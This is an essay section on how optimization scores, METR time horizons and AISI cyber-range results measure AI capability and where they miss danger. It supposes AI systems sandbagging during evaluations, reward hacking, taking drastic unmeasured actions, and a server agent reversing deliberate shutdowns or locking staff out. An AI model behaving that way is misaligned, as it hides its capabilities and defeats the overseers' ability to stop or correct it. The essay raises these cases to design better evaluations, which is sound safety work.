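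### Consequences that bits leave out

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about measuring optimization power imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun that captures its energy, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived. Yudkowsky's formula assigns this about 1 bit, the same as sealing the coin tails-up in a display case, because a fair coin fails to land heads about half the time anyway.

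The Dyson sphere adds almost nothing to the score, so someone watching the score would see no sign of the most drastic thing the AI did. If the sphere cuts the chance of heads from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the average rises by about a billionth of a bit.

Bostock's impact measure could detect it, but only if the list of outcomes includes the state of the solar system. If the list contains just "heads" and "not heads", the impact is also about 1 bit.

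A low average score can also hide rare successes. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of achieving something that would happen one time in a billion by default. Each success scores about 30 bits, but the policy averages 0.3 bits, less than a third of the score for reliably winning a coin toss. If it can make 100 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this is dangerous depends on what one success would do and whether the failures would alert anyone.

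Finally, a policy may not do its best during a test. A language model that recognizes an evaluation could hold back or behave better than it would elsewhere. A low score is evidence of safety only to the extent that we have reason to rule this out.

### What evaluators report

Evaluators of current AI models mostly report how often agents complete difficult tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, summarizes its results as time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve that relates success to task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

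Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as of October 6, 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and each ratio is one estimate divided by the other.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 min (21 to 105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 min (32 to 132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 min (27 to 170) | 10.3 |
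| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 min (52 to 159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 min (24 to 109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6 to 6.7) | 5.6 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of between 4 and 10, and it can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap too much for either comparison to be reliable. If the fitted curves held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 3 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

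The estimates also change with the method. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January after changing its task suite, though most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. In March it corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. It now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, a range that includes the 50% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. Its page was last updated in May and has no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or anything newer.

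An agent with a 50% success rate may complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this pattern, the agent would complete about two thirds of the tasks within six attempts at each, compared with 98% if every attempt had a 50% chance of success. Estimating what an agent could do by trying repeatedly therefore requires results for individual tasks, which also show whether its failures are consistent or random.

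The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) completed a network range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, in 3 of 10 runs in 2026. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 7–65% and 26–88%, so any true success rate between 26% and 65% is consistent with both results. If the checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about 37% of the time. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, the intervals would be 21–40% and 50–70%, and the improvement would be clear.

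Ten runs are good evidence that both checkpoints can complete the range, since one genuine success from each is enough to show that, but they are too few to show reliably that one checkpoint is better than the other.

These tests cover more of the argument from robustness to danger than a grid world does, but not all of it. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A network range tests several skills together, but all within one field. Both test persistence, because one long task can't be split into many short ones, but not necessarily persistence against an opponent. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with no one trying to stop the agent. Completing a range is evidence that an agent can overcome resistance only if defenders were there to notice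 the attack and respond.

The tests provide the least evidence about a model's goals, because the evaluator assigns the goal. A high score shows that a model can pursue an assigned outcome for a long time, but not what it would pursue if left to itself. Reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended, are the clearest exceptions. METR looks for these with automated and human checks and changes the scores where necessary. That makes the capability estimate more accurate, but a separate count of the hacks would help anyone worried about unwanted goals.

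### Facts to establish before calling a reading dangerous

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers. In tests, engineers cause random faults, and the agent restores service in 95% of cases. This is robust steering, and it is probably what the company wants. To judge whether it is also dangerous, we need several facts beyond this success rate.

We need to know what the agent has access to. An agent that can only restart three programs is in much the same position as the checkers program. One that can change passwords, rent more computers or message the staff could affect the people who might want to stop it. The relevant skills then include persuasion and security as well as server repair, and we would need a score for each.

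We also need to know which outcome the agent is steering toward. Tests with accidental faults can't show whether it aims to keep the service running always or only when the company wants it running, because restoring the service achieves both. The engineers therefore have to include deliberate shutdowns in the tests and record whether the agent leaves the service off. They should do this in conditions that the agent can't easily distinguish from ordinary work.

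The harm from a single failure matters as well. If the agent reversed one deliberate shutdown in 200, it would pass a test of 20 shutdowns about 90% of the time. That failure rate may be tolerable if the staff can switch the service off again, but not if they shut it down because it was leaking medical records, or if the agent locks them out after bringing it back.
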